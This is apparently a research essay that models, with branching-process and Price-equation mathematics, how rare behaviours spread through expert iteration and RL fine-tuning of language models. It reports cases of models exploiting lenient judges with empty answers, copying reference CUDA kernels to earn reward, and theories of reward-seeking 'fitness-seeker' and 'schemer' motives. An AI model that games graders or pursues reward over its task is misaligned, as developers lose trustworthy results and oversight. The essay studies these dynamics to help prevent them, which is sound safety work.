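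In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the first kind to take hold was the one with the highest product of sampling rate and acceptance rate. It was also the kind the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs. No kind took hold in these runs if it started with fewer than about 1.9 expected rewarded answers per training step of 256 attempts. That threshold should not carry over to expert iteration, because a single GRPO step changes the model only slightly, and the kinds that took hold had each collected between 234 and 804 rewarded answers by the time they did. A round of expert iteration trains much longer on each batch, so far fewer rewarded answers could be enough.

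### The fate of a single copy

Suppose that exactly one attempt with the behavior gets into the training set, that every round keeps the same number of attempts, and that each new model produces attempts with and without the behavior in the same proportions as its training data. While the behavior is rare, an ordinary kept attempt then leaves an average of one successor among the next round's kept attempts, and an attempt with the behavior leaves an average of w. The actual number varies, and if the one attempt with the behavior leaves no successors, the behavior disappears from the data.

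Geneticists solved this problem for a new mutation in a large population. *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* (Charlesworth, 2022) describes how Ronald Fisher modeled the mutation's spread as a branching process, in which each copy independently leaves a Poisson-distributed number of copies. J. B. S. Haldane later worked out the probability that the mutation is never lost.

Call that probability S. Each successor of the first copy starts a line of its own, which also survives with probability S. The number of surviving lines then has a Poisson distribution with mean w·S, and the behavior disappears only if there are none, so

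1 − S = e^(−wS).

The equation has a positive solution only if w is greater than 1. The table gives S for three selection ratios. Its last two columns also account for the chance that the first round keeps no copies. If the expected number of copies kept in that round is λ, the behavior survives with probability 1 − e^(−λS).

| Selection ratio w | Lost in the next round | Survival of one copy, S | Survival if λ = 0.4 | Survival if λ = 8 |
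|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 33% | 0.18 | 7% | 76% |
| 2 | 14% | 0.80 | 27% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.99 | 33% | 99.96% |

A behavior with a 10% advantage is therefore more likely than not to disappear if it starts from one copy, which Charlesworth says often surprises students. If w is 5, one copy is nearly always enough for the behavior to survive, and the main risk is that the first round keeps no copies. This is why even the strongest behavior in the table survives only a third of the time when λ is 0.4.

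Haldane found that for a small advantage s, where w = 1 + s, the survival probability S is about 2s. With s = 0.1 this gives 0.20, close to the exact 0.18. *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* (Bürger, 2026) gives the next term, so that S ≈ 2s − (8/3)s², or 0.17 for the same s. Neither formula works for the strong selection that filters can produce. At w = 2, Haldane's rule gives a probability of 2 and the longer formula gives a negative number.

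In the equation, survival means never dying out, but developers often stop after about three rounds. A single copy with w = 1.1 has descendants three rounds later 44% of the time, compared with 37% for a copy with no advantage. Over such a short run, luck affects whether a behavior is still present more than a small advantage does.

The Poisson assumption may also be too optimistic. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the survival chance more generally as 2s/ρ², where s is the advantage and ρ² is the variance in the number of offspring. For a Poisson distribution with a mean near 1, ρ² is about 1. If copying were more uneven, with a variance of 4, a 10% advantage would give a survival chance of about 5% instead of 20%. Fine-tuning could well be this uneven, since a model might apply one example to a whole family of similar problems or learn nothing from it, but the actual variance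 for language models is unknown.

### Loss without extinction

In the branching process, a lineage that reaches zero copies never returns, but a behavior that disappears from one round's training data can reappear in a later round. The exponential function that converts a language model's raw scores to probabilities is never exactly zero. Unless the developer uses a sampling method that cuts off unlikely words, every response therefore keeps some probability, even if the training set has no example of it.

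The chance that a missed behavior returns depends on whether each round trains from the base model or from the previous round's model. Starting from the base model restores the behavior's original rate before the new training begins. If fine-tuning on examples without the behavior leaves that rate roughly unchanged, each round has about the same chance of finding it. With an average of 0.4 copies kept per round (λ = 0.4), the chance of keeping at least one is 33% in a single round and 70% over three rounds. Under continued training, the rate can fall further with each round that keeps no example. If each such round halved the rate, λ would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 and then 0.1, and the chance over three rounds would be 50%.

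A behavior can still disappear for practical purposes. In two of their runs, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same two kinds of empty answer and then trained it against the same judge, changing only the random seed. The judge accepted the first kind 61% of the time and the second 90% of the time, but the model gave the first kind several times as often, and it took hold first in both runs. In one run, the second kind took hold 20 steps later and eventually replaced the first. In the other, the second kind had dropped out of the model's outputs and did not return in the 300 steps of training, although it had started out slightly more common than in the run where it took over. Two runs can't establish how often this happens, but they are consistent with luck deciding the outcome while a behavior is rare.

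### Caps and problems that nothing else solves

Once a behavior passes the filter, its influence depends on how many other examples are in the training set. Most of those other examples usually come from easy problems. Chaudhry used 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard problems and kept every correct answer except exact duplicates. Only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers, or 7%, came from hard problems. If Chaudhry had kept at most one correct answer per problem, as in STaR, hard problems would have supplied 29 of 95 examples, or 31%, assuming the five unsolved problems were all hard.

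A cap on how many passing attempts are kept per problem therefore helps a behavior that is useful mainly on hard problems. For example, suppose there are 900 easy problems on which every attempt passes and 100 hard ones on which only attempts with the behavior pass. The model makes 32 attempts at each problem, and the behavior appears in 0.1% of attempts on both kinds. If a problem has more passing attempts than the cap allows, the developer chooses at random which ones to keep.

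| Most kept per problem | Expected copies of the behavior | Total kept | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 32 | 28,803 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 12.2 | 9,003 | 0.14% |
| 1 | 4.1 | 903 | 0.45% |

The behavior's share barely rises without a cap but rises more than fourfold with a cap of one, because the easy problems lose most of their examples and the hard ones lose almost none. The cap also reduces the expected number of copies from 32 to 4.1, which raises the chance of keeping none from a negligible level to about 2%. In a much smaller round, the same cap could remove a rare behavior altogether.

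The effect comes from differences between problems. If, on a given problem, attempts with the behavior pass as often as ordinary attempts, picking at random among the passing attempts leaves the behavior's share unchanged on average.

*Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model nearly always failed on about 18% of the problems in a large collection. On some of them, it gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. An unusual approach that avoids that mistake could supply all of the kept examples for such a problem.

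Some developers also make more attempts at problems the model has not yet solved. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a procedure that makes 2 attempts at every problem, then 10 more at those still unsolved, and then 100 more at those that remain. A behavior that appears in 0.1% of attempts has a 0.2% chance of appearing in the first 2 and an 11% chance of appearing at least once in all 112. Because the extra attempts go only to unsolved problems, a correct solution that uses the behavior would have no earlier correct solutions to compete with.

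The only successful attempts on a hard problem may be ones that cheat. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The model had to replace a reference program with a faster one of its own, and the reward depended on correct output and speed. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied or called the reference program instead. Under the scoring rule they later chose, an exact copy would score about 1.3 points for giving the right output at the original speed, while a failed kernel would score zero.

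Baronio and colleagues explain that when the model could not write correct kernels, the hacked ones were likely the only ones to earn a reward. GRPO then reinforced them disproportionately, because it divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. If rewards were 0 or 1, a lone success among their 16 attempts per task would get nearly four times as much reinforcement as each success would if half the attempts succeeded. Expert iteration gives every kept example equal weight. But if only the hack succeeded on a task, it would still supply all of that task's training data, and a cap on examples per task would give the task nearly as much weight as one with many honest solutions.

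Their main remedy was to switch to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters. A model that can write correct kernels gets more of its ordinary attempts accepted, which reduces the advantage of hacking. The problem remained, though, because the stronger model sometimes rewrote only the simple operations and left the computationally heavy ones to the original library, so they added a rule that gave such answers no reward. The case supports the point about competition, but it isn't evidence that a very rare behavior can spread, because they didn't report how common hacking was before training.

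Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty more directly by running the same judges and starting models on hard and easy problems. In 7 of 12 matched pairs, the model exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and no pair showed the reverse. The judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of all attempts on hard problems and about two-thirds on easy ones. If such a judge accepted an empty answer 60% of the time, empty answers would have a selection ratio of about 3 on the hard problems and slightly below 1 on the easy ones. Expert iteration with that judge would spread empty answers when training on the hard problems and slowly remove them when training on the easy ones.

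## How a general tendency competes with task-specific skill

The calculations so far kept acceptance rates fixed from round to round, so a favored behavior never lost its advantage. In practice, training also improves a model's ordinary attempts. The model learns the expected answer format, the standard steps for one kind of problem, and the mistakes to avoid on another. These habits make up local skill, the ability to succeed on one kind of task in ways that do not carry over to others. As local skill grows, the selection ratio falls toward 1. A rare behavior that helps on many tasks therefore has to spread before the model learns to do well on each task without it.

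### A race against ordinary improvement

Suppose 0.1% of attempts initially show a behavior, and attempts that show it always pass. Ordinary attempts pass 20% of the time in the first round, and task-specific skill raises that rate to 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% in the next four rounds. Each round then multiplies the behavior's odds by 1 divided by the ordinary pass rate for that round.

| Round | Ordinary acceptance rate | Selection ratio | Share after the round | Share if the ratio stayed at 5 |
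|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 2.5 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 60% | 1.67 | 2.0% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 80% | 1.25 | 2.5% | 38.5% |
| 5 | 90% | 1.11 | 2.8% | 75.8% |

Five rounds multiply the behavior's odds by 29, compared with 3,125 at a constant ratio of 5. If the ordinary acceptance rate then stayed at 90%, the behavior would need another 34 rounds to reach half of all attempts. If ordinary attempts kept improving, it might never reach half. For example, if their failure rate started at 80% and halved every round, the ratios would approach 1 so quickly that their product would never exceed about 12.8, and the behavior's share would level off just below 1.3%.

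The outcome would be different if each round brought a new kind of task, where task-specific skill from earlier rounds didn't help and ordinary attempts again passed only 20% of the time. The ratio would then return to 5 every round, as long as the behavior also worked on the new tasks. A habit of testing answers on small examples might still work, but a memorized formula would not.

### Spreading without causing success

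When acceptance rates change, the selection ratio has to be worked out again for each round. The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, does this for any trait that one can measure. Let qᵢ be the share of type i, fᵢ its fitness (here, its acceptance rate), and zᵢ the value of the trait in that type. After selection, the share of descendants that come from type i is qᵢ′ = qᵢ·fᵢ/f̄, and their average trait value is zᵢ′. The change in the overall average is Σqᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σqᵢzᵢ. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, adds and subtracts Σqᵢ′zᵢ, which splits the change into two parts:

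Δz̄ = Σ(Δqᵢ)·zᵢ + Σqᵢ′·(Δzᵢ).

The first part comes from changes in how common the types are, and the second from changes in the trait between a type and its descendants. In statistical notation, this becomes

f̄·Δz̄ = Cov(f, z) + E[f·Δz].

The covariance Cov(f, z) is positive when types with higher values of the trait tend to have higher fitness. For a yes/no trait, *The Price equation program* (2018) sets z to 1 for individuals with the trait and 0 for the others, so the average of z is the trait's share p. If copying is faithful, the second term is zero and the change in share depends only on the covariance, which for two kinds of attempts is p(1 − p)(a − b). In the earlier example, with acceptance rates a = 50% and b = 10%, a share of 0.1% gives a covariance of 0.0004. Dividing by the overall acceptance rate of 10.04% gives a rise of 0.4 percentage points, the same as the odds recursion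 gave.

The equation requires the behavior to be associated with acceptance, but not to cause it. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts are careful and pass 60% of the time, while the other 80% are careless and pass 10% of the time. A stock phrase that has no effect on the answer appears in 2% of careful attempts and 0.1% of careless ones. The phrase then appears in 0.48% of all attempts but 1.24% of the kept ones, because the filter keeps a larger share of the careful attempts. Attempts with the phrase pass 52% of the time and others 20%, so someone who looked only at acceptance rates might conclude that the phrase helped.

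Geneticists call this kind of spread hitchhiking. After a second round, 90% of attempts are careful and 1.8% contain the phrase. That share can't rise above 2%, the phrase's share among careful attempts, because the filter favors careful attempts equally whether or not they contain it. A rare behavior can become dominant this way only if nearly all successful-type attempts already include it. Remarks about the grader could also spread this way if they tend to occur in long, careful reasoning. A developer could test whether the remarks themselves help by deleting them partway through an attempt, letting the model continue, and comparing pass rates with and without the deletion.

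The second term of the equation, E[f·Δz], covers everything other than selection, including copying errors in retraining.

The biologists Martin Nowak and Matthijs van Veelen, among other critics, call the equation a tautology. Frank had used the word himself and accepts it, because the equation holds for any two populations whose members can be matched as ancestors and descendants. He argues that the equation is still useful for separating selection from other causes of change. He also agrees that it can't follow evolution over several rounds without added assumptions about what happens to fitness. In the race above, the covariance in round 1 is the same whether or not ordinary attempts later improve, so it isn't enough to predict which column of the table the behavior will follow.

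Frank points out that one can calculate fitness in retrospect if one knows the ancestral and descendant populations and which ancestors each descendant came from. A developer who runs expert iteration has these records, because the filter logs which attempts it kept. Before each round's training, the developer can use the covariance between any behavior they can label and acceptance to measure how strongly that round's filter favors the behavior.

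### Selection among motives

The behavioral selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris proposed in December 2025, applies similar reasoning to cognitive patterns, meaning any computations inside an AI system that affect its actions. A pattern has influence to the extent that the system would act differently without it, and it gains influence when training reinforces the actions it leads to. To judge how strongly training favors a pattern, one works out which actions it would lead to and traces their consequences through a causal graph. This diagram runs from actions to test results and reward, and from reward to influence over the trained system.

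A pattern's covariance with success can last longer across changing tasks if the pattern is a motive. The stock phrase is associated with success through careful reasoning, and that association could disappear if the tasks changed. A motive to score well leads the model to choose whatever it expects to score well on the task at hand, so in a capable model the motive stays associated with success as tasks change. The model's own actions could still weaken this association. For example, a model that wanted a high number in a log file could edit the file, which would not increase the motive's influence unless training used that number as the reward.

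In the simplest version of the graph, three kinds of motive lead to the highest possible reward. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something closely tied to being reinforced, for its own sake. Schemers have a different long-term goal and seek reward because it helps them keep their influence until they can achieve that goal. The third kind is a combination of narrower drives, such as passing tests in programming tasks and pleasing the reader in conversations, which together produce the same behavior. Since all three act alike during training, selection by reward doesn't favor any of them, and the outcome depends on the original model's inclinations and on which motives are easiest for a network to learn.

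The main argument for a general motive is that training reinforces it on more tasks. When a model has no suitable habit for a task but can work out what would score well, training reinforces the reasoning that found the answer. That reasoning can also help on the next unfamiliar task, while a habit formed on one task is reinforced only on that task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives this as one reason that training may favor a single goal that applies in every context. It also suggests that schemers may turn into fitness-seekers, because the reasoning that connects reward to a long-term goal could fade if training never uses it.

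The argument is weaker if training uses only a few kinds of reward. A model with a separate drive for each kind would then do just as well, without spending time reasoning about the grader. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all. One reason is that developers can use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model that a normally unwanted behavior is acceptable during training. A model that intends to follow instructions can then earn full reward without developing a motive to seek reward.

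A more basic objection is that reward shapes a model's habits without becoming its goal. On this view, reward is the part of the training procedure that strengthens whatever computations came before it. A model that learned to write correct code because correct code was rewarded need not care about the reward, or even represent it. *Physics of RL*, a post about when reward-seeking should emerge, accepts that this is possible no matter how long training lasts. In the extreme case, the model could memorize a table of good actions for every training task.

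The objection to the claim that reinforcement learning must produce reward-seekers is strongest for systems that know nothing about reward when training begins. Language models have read about graders, rewards and training by then, so they can occasionally think about the grader, and training can reinforce that thought like any other. Whether it spreads depends on its advantage over the habits it competes with. The objection therefore undermines the claim but doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning sometimes produces reward-seekers. It also matters for interpreting evidence, since a model that writes about its score may be using "score" loosely to mean doing well.

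Mallen has since written that the model leaves out important influences on an AI system's motives. The largest omission is reflection, in which a system reasons about its own motives and revises them. Mallen thinks this might be the main cause of motives. Another omission is cultural change, since AI systems that share memories or messages could pass motives to one another after training ends. Both would matter less during a few rounds of expert iteration on mathematics problems than in a system that runs for months and keeps its memories.

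### The "Physics of RL" model

*Physics of RL* turns the argument about practice into a small mathematical model. It divides attempts into those that reason about reward and those that don't, in a set of environments, each of which is a kind of task with its own reward. Reward-seeking skill is the expected reward of an attempt that reasons about reward, and local skill is the expected reward of one that doesn't. If p is the share of reward-seeking attempts in an environment, a the reward-seeking skill and b the local skill, the expected reward is

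R = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

With rewards of 0 and 1, this is the overall acceptance rate from the odds recursion, except that a and b now change along with p. The post makes each of the three an S-shaped (sigmoid) function of an underlying score, which keeps it between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the scores. Both skills can eventually reach the maximum. Each improves in proportion to how many attempts use it, at a rate set by a constant called its learnability.

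One set of equations that fits this description comes from moving each score in the direction that increases R. It is a reconstruction, so the post's own equations may differ in detail. For a single environment,

- the score behind p changes at the rate p(1 − p)(a − b),
- the score behind a changes at the rate α·p·a(1 − a), and
- the score behind b changes at the rate β·(1 − p)·b(1 − b),

where α and β are the learnabilities of reward-seeking skill and local skill. The first line favors reward-seeking whenever a is greater than b. The other two describe the race. While reward-seeking is rare, nearly all attempts train local skill, so b rises quickly and a hardly changes.

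The post finds that reward-seeking can win in a single environment in two ways. It can start with a higher skill and spread before local skill catches up, which requires local skill to improve slowly. It can also start with no advantage but improve fast enough to overtake local skill despite getting less practice. The second way goes beyond Mallen and Shlegeris's original behavioral selection model, which did not treat speed of improvement as a separate advantage.

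Next, the post adds transfer between environments. Reasoning about the grader in one environment makes the model somewhat more likely to do so in the others, and skill can carry over too. If all environments are alike, the equations keep the same form as for one environment, but the effective learnabilities rise with the number of environments, N, and rise most for whatever transfers best. If the tendency to reason about reward transfers well and local skill hardly transfers, adding environments speeds up the growth of that tendency without speeding up the growth of skill. Reward-seeking then wins, even from a positive skill gap, if N is above a critical value.

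The reconstructed equations give a rough estimate of this number. Suppose reward-seeking starts at 0.1% with a fixed skill of 0.9, local skill starts at 0.2, and β is 1. While p is small, 1/p falls at a rate of about a − b, the skill gap, so reward-seeking becomes common only if the gap adds up to about 1,000 over time. In a single environment, local skill reaches 0.9 when the total is only about 5.5, so reward-seeking stays rare. Now suppose N environments share the tendency fully and local skill not at all. The score behind p then rises N times as fast, while each local skill improves at its old rate, so reward-seeking becomes common if N is above about 180. If reward-seeking starts at 0.01% instead, N must be above about 1,800.

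In this version, a tendency ten times as rare needs about ten times as many environments, so the relationship is a straight line on a log-log plot. *Physics of RL* also reports an approximately straight line. The line stayed approximately straight in simulations where the environments differed. Each environment was a point in space, transfer weakened with distance, and learnabilities and starting skills varied at random. The post tried three ways of scattering the points, including one in 100 dimensions, with up to 10,000 environments. It rescaled the distances for each arrangement to keep the critical number within a convenient range, so only the slopes of the lines are meaningful, not the numbers of environments.

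Rarity should matter much less in expert iteration than in policy-gradient training, because the odds recursion lacks the factor p(1 − p) that slows the growth of rare tendencies. For a tendency to grow from 0.1% of attempts to half, its log-odds must rise by 6.9. Starting from 0.01%, they must rise by 9.2. A tendency ten times as rare therefore needs only a third more cumulative advantage, rather than ten times as much, as long as the model makes enough attempts for the tendency to appear.

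The post describes several of its assumptions as strong and unrealistic, including that an attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking, that a single number can represent the tendency, and that contributions from different environments simply add up. It also assumes that learning to do a task better without reasoning about reward does not improve attempts that involve such reasoning. This assumption probably makes reward-seeking look too weak. A model that has learned to write good code can still do so while thinking about the grader, so local skill should raise a as well as b. However, the post also leaves out any disadvantage of reasoning about reward. For example, the reasoning makes attempts longer, which would favor local skill if the developer penalized long answers.

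The equations apply to reward-seeking and equally to any other tendency that helps on many tasks and transfers between them, such as checking one's work or doing arithmetic accurately. More varied training should therefore favor general tendencies of all kinds, so reward-seeking has to compete with harmless ones too. If careful checking produces passing answers as often as reasoning about the grader does, and starts out a hundred times as common, varied training alone gives reward-seeking no advantage over it.

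No experiment has yet measured the quantities in the model. The post calls extracting them from existing large training runs hopeless and proposes building small language models in which researchers can set them. Researchers would first fine-tune a small language model to reason about reward often enough for training to find the behavior, then compare training on one environment with training on many. The central prediction is that with more environments, less of this initial fine-tuning would be enough for reward-seeking to take over.

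### Selection among ready-made policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues ran a related experiment in July 2026, in which training selected between ways of responding that the model already had. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, they built a model out of two policies, or rules for responding, called Alice and Bob. Every prompt was a multiple-choice science question preceded by the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, and Bob did the reverse. Each policy's responses began with its name, so the researchers could see which policy was active.

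Researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, on 1,500 examples made from 375 questions, with equal numbers from two policies, Alice and Bob. The resulting model responded as each about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning on 480 prompts with label A, rewarding only correct answers, regardless of name. The probability of Alice rose to nearly 1. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A but fell from 0.40 to 0 under label B, although the questions were the same. Training on label B instead selected Bob and ruined performance under label A.

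The original Gemma model had answered 65% of these questions correctly, so training mostly changed which policy the model used and added little or no knowledge. If Alice's probability doubled, accuracy under label A should have doubled too, but it rose less. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* attributes this to measuring accuracy at temperature zero, where the model always chooses its most probable next word, which exaggerates small imbalances between the policies. In a preliminary test with ordinary random sampling, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

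The result is limited as evidence about rare behaviors in two ways. The mixture began near 50/50, so Alice only had to double, while a behavior that starts at one in a thousand has to become 500 times as common to reach half. Selection was also as strong as possible, because Bob never earned a reward under label A. In idealized expert iteration, a single round would have removed Bob completely, whatever Alice's starting share.

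A larger version of the experiment more closely resembles the competition between general and local behavior. It had six labels, A to F, and twenty policies, each answering under a different set of three labels and refusing under the other three. The researchers trained on labels A, D and F. Only one policy answered under all three of these, while nine answered under two and nine under one. The probability of the policy that answered under all three rose from roughly 0.05 to 1. Accuracy reached about 60% under the trained labels and fell to zero under the others.

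This case shows why the variety of tasks matters. Training on label A alone would have rewarded ten of the twenty policies equally, and all three labels were needed to favor one policy over all the others. Selection was still gradual because the closest competitors received two-thirds as much reward as the winner. If the twenty policies had started with equal shares in the idealized loop, the winner's share would have reached 10% after one round and 55% after six.

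Barzdukas and colleagues also proved what happens in general when policy-gradient training adjusts the shares of fixed policies. Their Proposition 2.1 has two parts. First, the share of every policy with less than the maximum reward falls to zero in the long run. Second, if two policies both earn the maximum reward, the ratio of the more common one to the less common one keeps increasing. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* gives a short proof of the second part. For two such policies with shares xᵢ and xⱼ,

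the rate of change of ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = (xᵢ − xⱼ)(r* − r̄),

where r* is the maximum reward and r̄ the current average. As long as some attempts earn less than the maximum, the right side is positive whenever policy i is more common, so its lead keeps growing.

The effect can be large. Suppose two equally rewarded policies start at 6% and 3%, and a worse one makes up the other 91%. Under the proposition's equations, the two better policies are at about 96% and 3% by the time the worse one has fallen to 1%. Under the odds recursion, they would be at 66% and 33%, because selection multiplies both by the same factor. Policy-gradient training can therefore suppress a rare behavior that works as well as a common one, while expert iteration would keep their ratio the same, apart from drift.

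A third experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues hints at this. They labeled questions with years and fine-tuned on examples from three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. These policies made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the examples, respectively. Training on 2025 questions rewarded the 2025 and 2026 policies equally, and the 2025 policy's share rose to 81%. If the two had kept their original 3-to-1 ratio, it could not have risen above 75%. The difference is small, and fine-tuning may not have reproduced the intended ratio exactly. Further training on 2026 questions raised the 2026 policy's share to 96%, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout because no policy answered them. Even the rarest policy started at about 5%, fifty times the share of a one-in-a-thousand behavior.

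A common policy can also stay ahead for a while of one that earns more reward. Geodesic simulated a choice between a faithful approach to a task that succeeded 80% of the time and a hack that always earned the reward. When the two started out equally common, the hack became dominant. When the hack was rare enough, the model first learned to do the task faithfully and learned the hack only after much more training. With small batches of attempts, the hack sometimes took over early even from starting points that looked safe on average, because a few lucky samples gave it a lead. In the odds recursion, the hack has a selection ratio of only 1.25 against faithful attempts. It becomes more common relative to them from the first round, but if it starts out a thousand times rarer, it takes 31 rounds to become equally common.

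Geodesic also simulated two motives that led to the same actions in training but different ones elsewhere. Both motives earned the same reward, and runs that started with different mixtures of them had identical training curves. After training, only the run that had started with more of the aligned motive behaved well on new tasks. In expert iteration, a filter based only on actions would pass both motives at the same rate, a selection ratio of 1. If reward-seeking started out a thousand times rarer than an honest motive, it would stay a thousand times rarer.

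## How retraining carries the selected behavior into the next round

The odds recursion assumes that the retrained model shows the behavior as often as it appears in the filtered data. But fine-tuning may stop before the model matches the data, and developers often deliberately keep the model close to its original state. Both can move a rare behavior back toward its starting share in every round, so the behavior can spread only if filtering raises its share by more than these effects lower it.

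### What passes between rounds

Retraining from the base model each round passes on only the selected data. Continuing to train the latest model also passes on its weights, which can hold changes that no longer show up in the newest data. *B-STaR* (2024) describes a version that also passes on the optimizer state, the training algorithm's running record of recent updates.

The starting point matters because real fits don't match their training data perfectly. If they did, the data alone would determine the next model's share, and both approaches would give the same result.

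Developers disagree about which approach works better. In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) ran STaR both ways on small language models. Continued training raised average accuracy from 73.6% to 79.0%, and from 67.8% to 78.8% in a variant that trained on every correct sample. On the six main benchmarks, about four-fifths of STaR's gain came from one test of causal reasoning, where accuracy rose from 53.4% to 94.2%. The other five gains were between 0.5 and 3.8 percentage points.

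Short training runs may explain part of the advantage. In this setup, STaR's first round trains on only 320 examples, and that number grows by 20% each round. A refitted model has only the latest round's updates, while a continued model also keeps all the earlier ones.

Singh and colleagues retrained from the base model each round to keep the model close to it, and this improved results on a programming test outside the training set. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) also reports a small advantage for starting from the base. Its method scored 96% as high when training began from an already fine-tuned model. Koh and colleagues' results are compatible with these because they measured accuracy on the kind of task they trained on. Continued training may move a model further toward the selected data, while retraining from the base preserves more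 of the original model's abilities.

### The anchoring threshold

The simplest form of anchoring mixes original data into every training set. Suppose a fraction m of the training set is original data, in which the behavior has its starting share p₀, and the rest is attempts that passed the filter. If the model copies this mixture faithfully, its new share is

p′ = m·p₀ + (1 − m)·w·p / (1 + (w − 1)·p).

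The fraction at the end is the odds recursion, written in terms of the selection ratio w. While the behavior is rare, the denominator is close to 1, which leaves

p′ ≈ m·p₀ + (1 − m)·w·p.

Each round multiplies the behavior's current share by (1 − m)·w and adds a small, constant amount from the original data. Growth compounds only if (1 − m)·w is greater than 1. The table shows the share of a behavior that starts at 0.1%, both when half of each training set is original data and when none of it is.

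| Rounds completed | w = 5, no original data | w = 5, half original | w = 1.5, no original data | w = 1.5, half original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.15% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 2.0% | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| 5 | 75.8% | 9.8% | 0.75% | 0.18% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 36.5% | 5.5% | 0.19% |
| Long run | 100% | 38% | 100% | 0.2% |

With w = 5, the product is 2.5, and the behavior spreads until its share settles near 38%. This level is ((1 − m)·w − 1) / (w − 1), which comes from setting p′ equal to p and ignoring the tiny p₀. Even unlimited selection couldn't raise the share much above 1 − m, because the original data almost never shows the behavior. With w = 1.5, the product is 0.75, and the share settles at about m·p₀ / (1 − (1 − m)·w), which is twice its starting value.

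A behavior can still spread if the fraction of original data is below 1 − 1/w. This limit is 80% for w = 5 and about 9% for w = 1.1, so a little original data is enough to keep a behavior with a slight advantage from spreading.

The threshold also matters when the selection ratio falls during training. In the earlier example of competition with local skill, the behavior reached 2.8% after five rounds. If half of each training set had been original data, it would have peaked at 0.42% after two rounds and fallen back to 0.22% by the fifth. With anchoring, a shrinking advantage can make a behavior decline while the filter still selects for it, instead of only slowing its growth.

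Keeping samples from earlier rounds has a weaker effect. They dilute the newest samples, but they also passed the filter, so a rare behavior still grows whenever w is above 1. If each training set combined equal numbers of samples from the last three rounds, a rare behavior with w = 5 would eventually grow about 2.6-fold per round instead of fivefold.

### Partial fits and penalties

An incomplete fit can keep the behavior's share closer to the base model's, even with no original data in the training set. Suppose each fit starts from the base model and closes only a fraction α of the gap between the base model's share and the share in the new data. The new share is then (1 − α) times p₀ plus α times the share in the data, which is the mixing formula with 1 − α in place of m. A fit that closes half the gap therefore has the same effect as a training set that is half original data.

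Under continued training, a partial fit starts from the current share p. While the behavior is rare, each round multiplies its share by

1 + α·(w − 1),

which is greater than 1 whenever the filter favors the behavior. With α = 0.5 and w = 1.5, the share grows by 25% per round under continued training. Under refitting, it never gets above 0.2%. Incomplete training only delays a favored behavior in the first case, but can stop it in the second.

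The calculation assumes that a refit closes part of the gap in share. If it instead closed half the gap in log-odds, the odds would settle at w times their original value, and the behavior with w = 5 would stop at 0.5% rather than 38%. Neural networks might follow either pattern or neither, so the threshold is more reliable for mixed data than for incomplete training.

A penalty on distance from the original model can also be equivalent to mixing. Suppose training minimizes the average of −log p over the kept samples plus λ times the KL divergence from the base to the new model. For a single choice, such as the next word, both terms average −log p, one over the new data and the other over the base's probabilities. The best fit is therefore a weighted average of the two, with

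m = λ / (1 + λ).

A coefficient of 0.1 corresponds to about 9% original data, so it would stop only behaviors with a selection ratio below 1.1.

Ferbach and colleagues proved a related result for their loop with user picks, where K, the number of candidates, caps how much an output can gain in one round and so takes the place of the largest possible selection ratio. Their theorem says that if (1 − m)·K is less than 1, the model stays within a fixed distance of the original forever. In the notation used here, the bound is

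KL(p_t ‖ p_ref) ≤ log[ m / (1 − (1 − m)·K) ],

where p_t is the model after t rounds and p_ref is the source of the original data. The quantity inside the brackets also limits individual outputs. If no output is more than C times as likely as in the original, the next round can make it at most m + (1 − m)·K·C times as likely, and this equals C when C is the quantity in brackets. With four candidates and 80% original data, for example, no output ever becomes more than four times as likely, so a behavior that starts at 0.1% cannot exceed 0.4%.

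The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since few outputs gain by the full factor of K. A second theorem guarantees that the average of e^r, where r is the reward, still ends up above its starting level, so anchoring does not cancel all the benefit of selection. Ferbach and colleagues saw both effects when they mixed original and generated pictures at a ratio of two to one and used the classifier's confidence as the reward. The average reward rose and then leveled off, while the ten classes stayed about equally common. Without the original pictures, some classes had become more common than others.

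### The weight on a rare success

Reinforcement learning can also anchor a model with a penalty, but it may give a rare success more weight than expert iteration does. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out what happens in GRPO when every reward is 0 or 1. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the average reward that GRPO subtracts is p, and the standard deviation it divides by is √(p(1 − p)). A success therefore gets the weight

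(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p),

and a failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.001, the weight on a success is about 32. At p = 0.5 it is 1.

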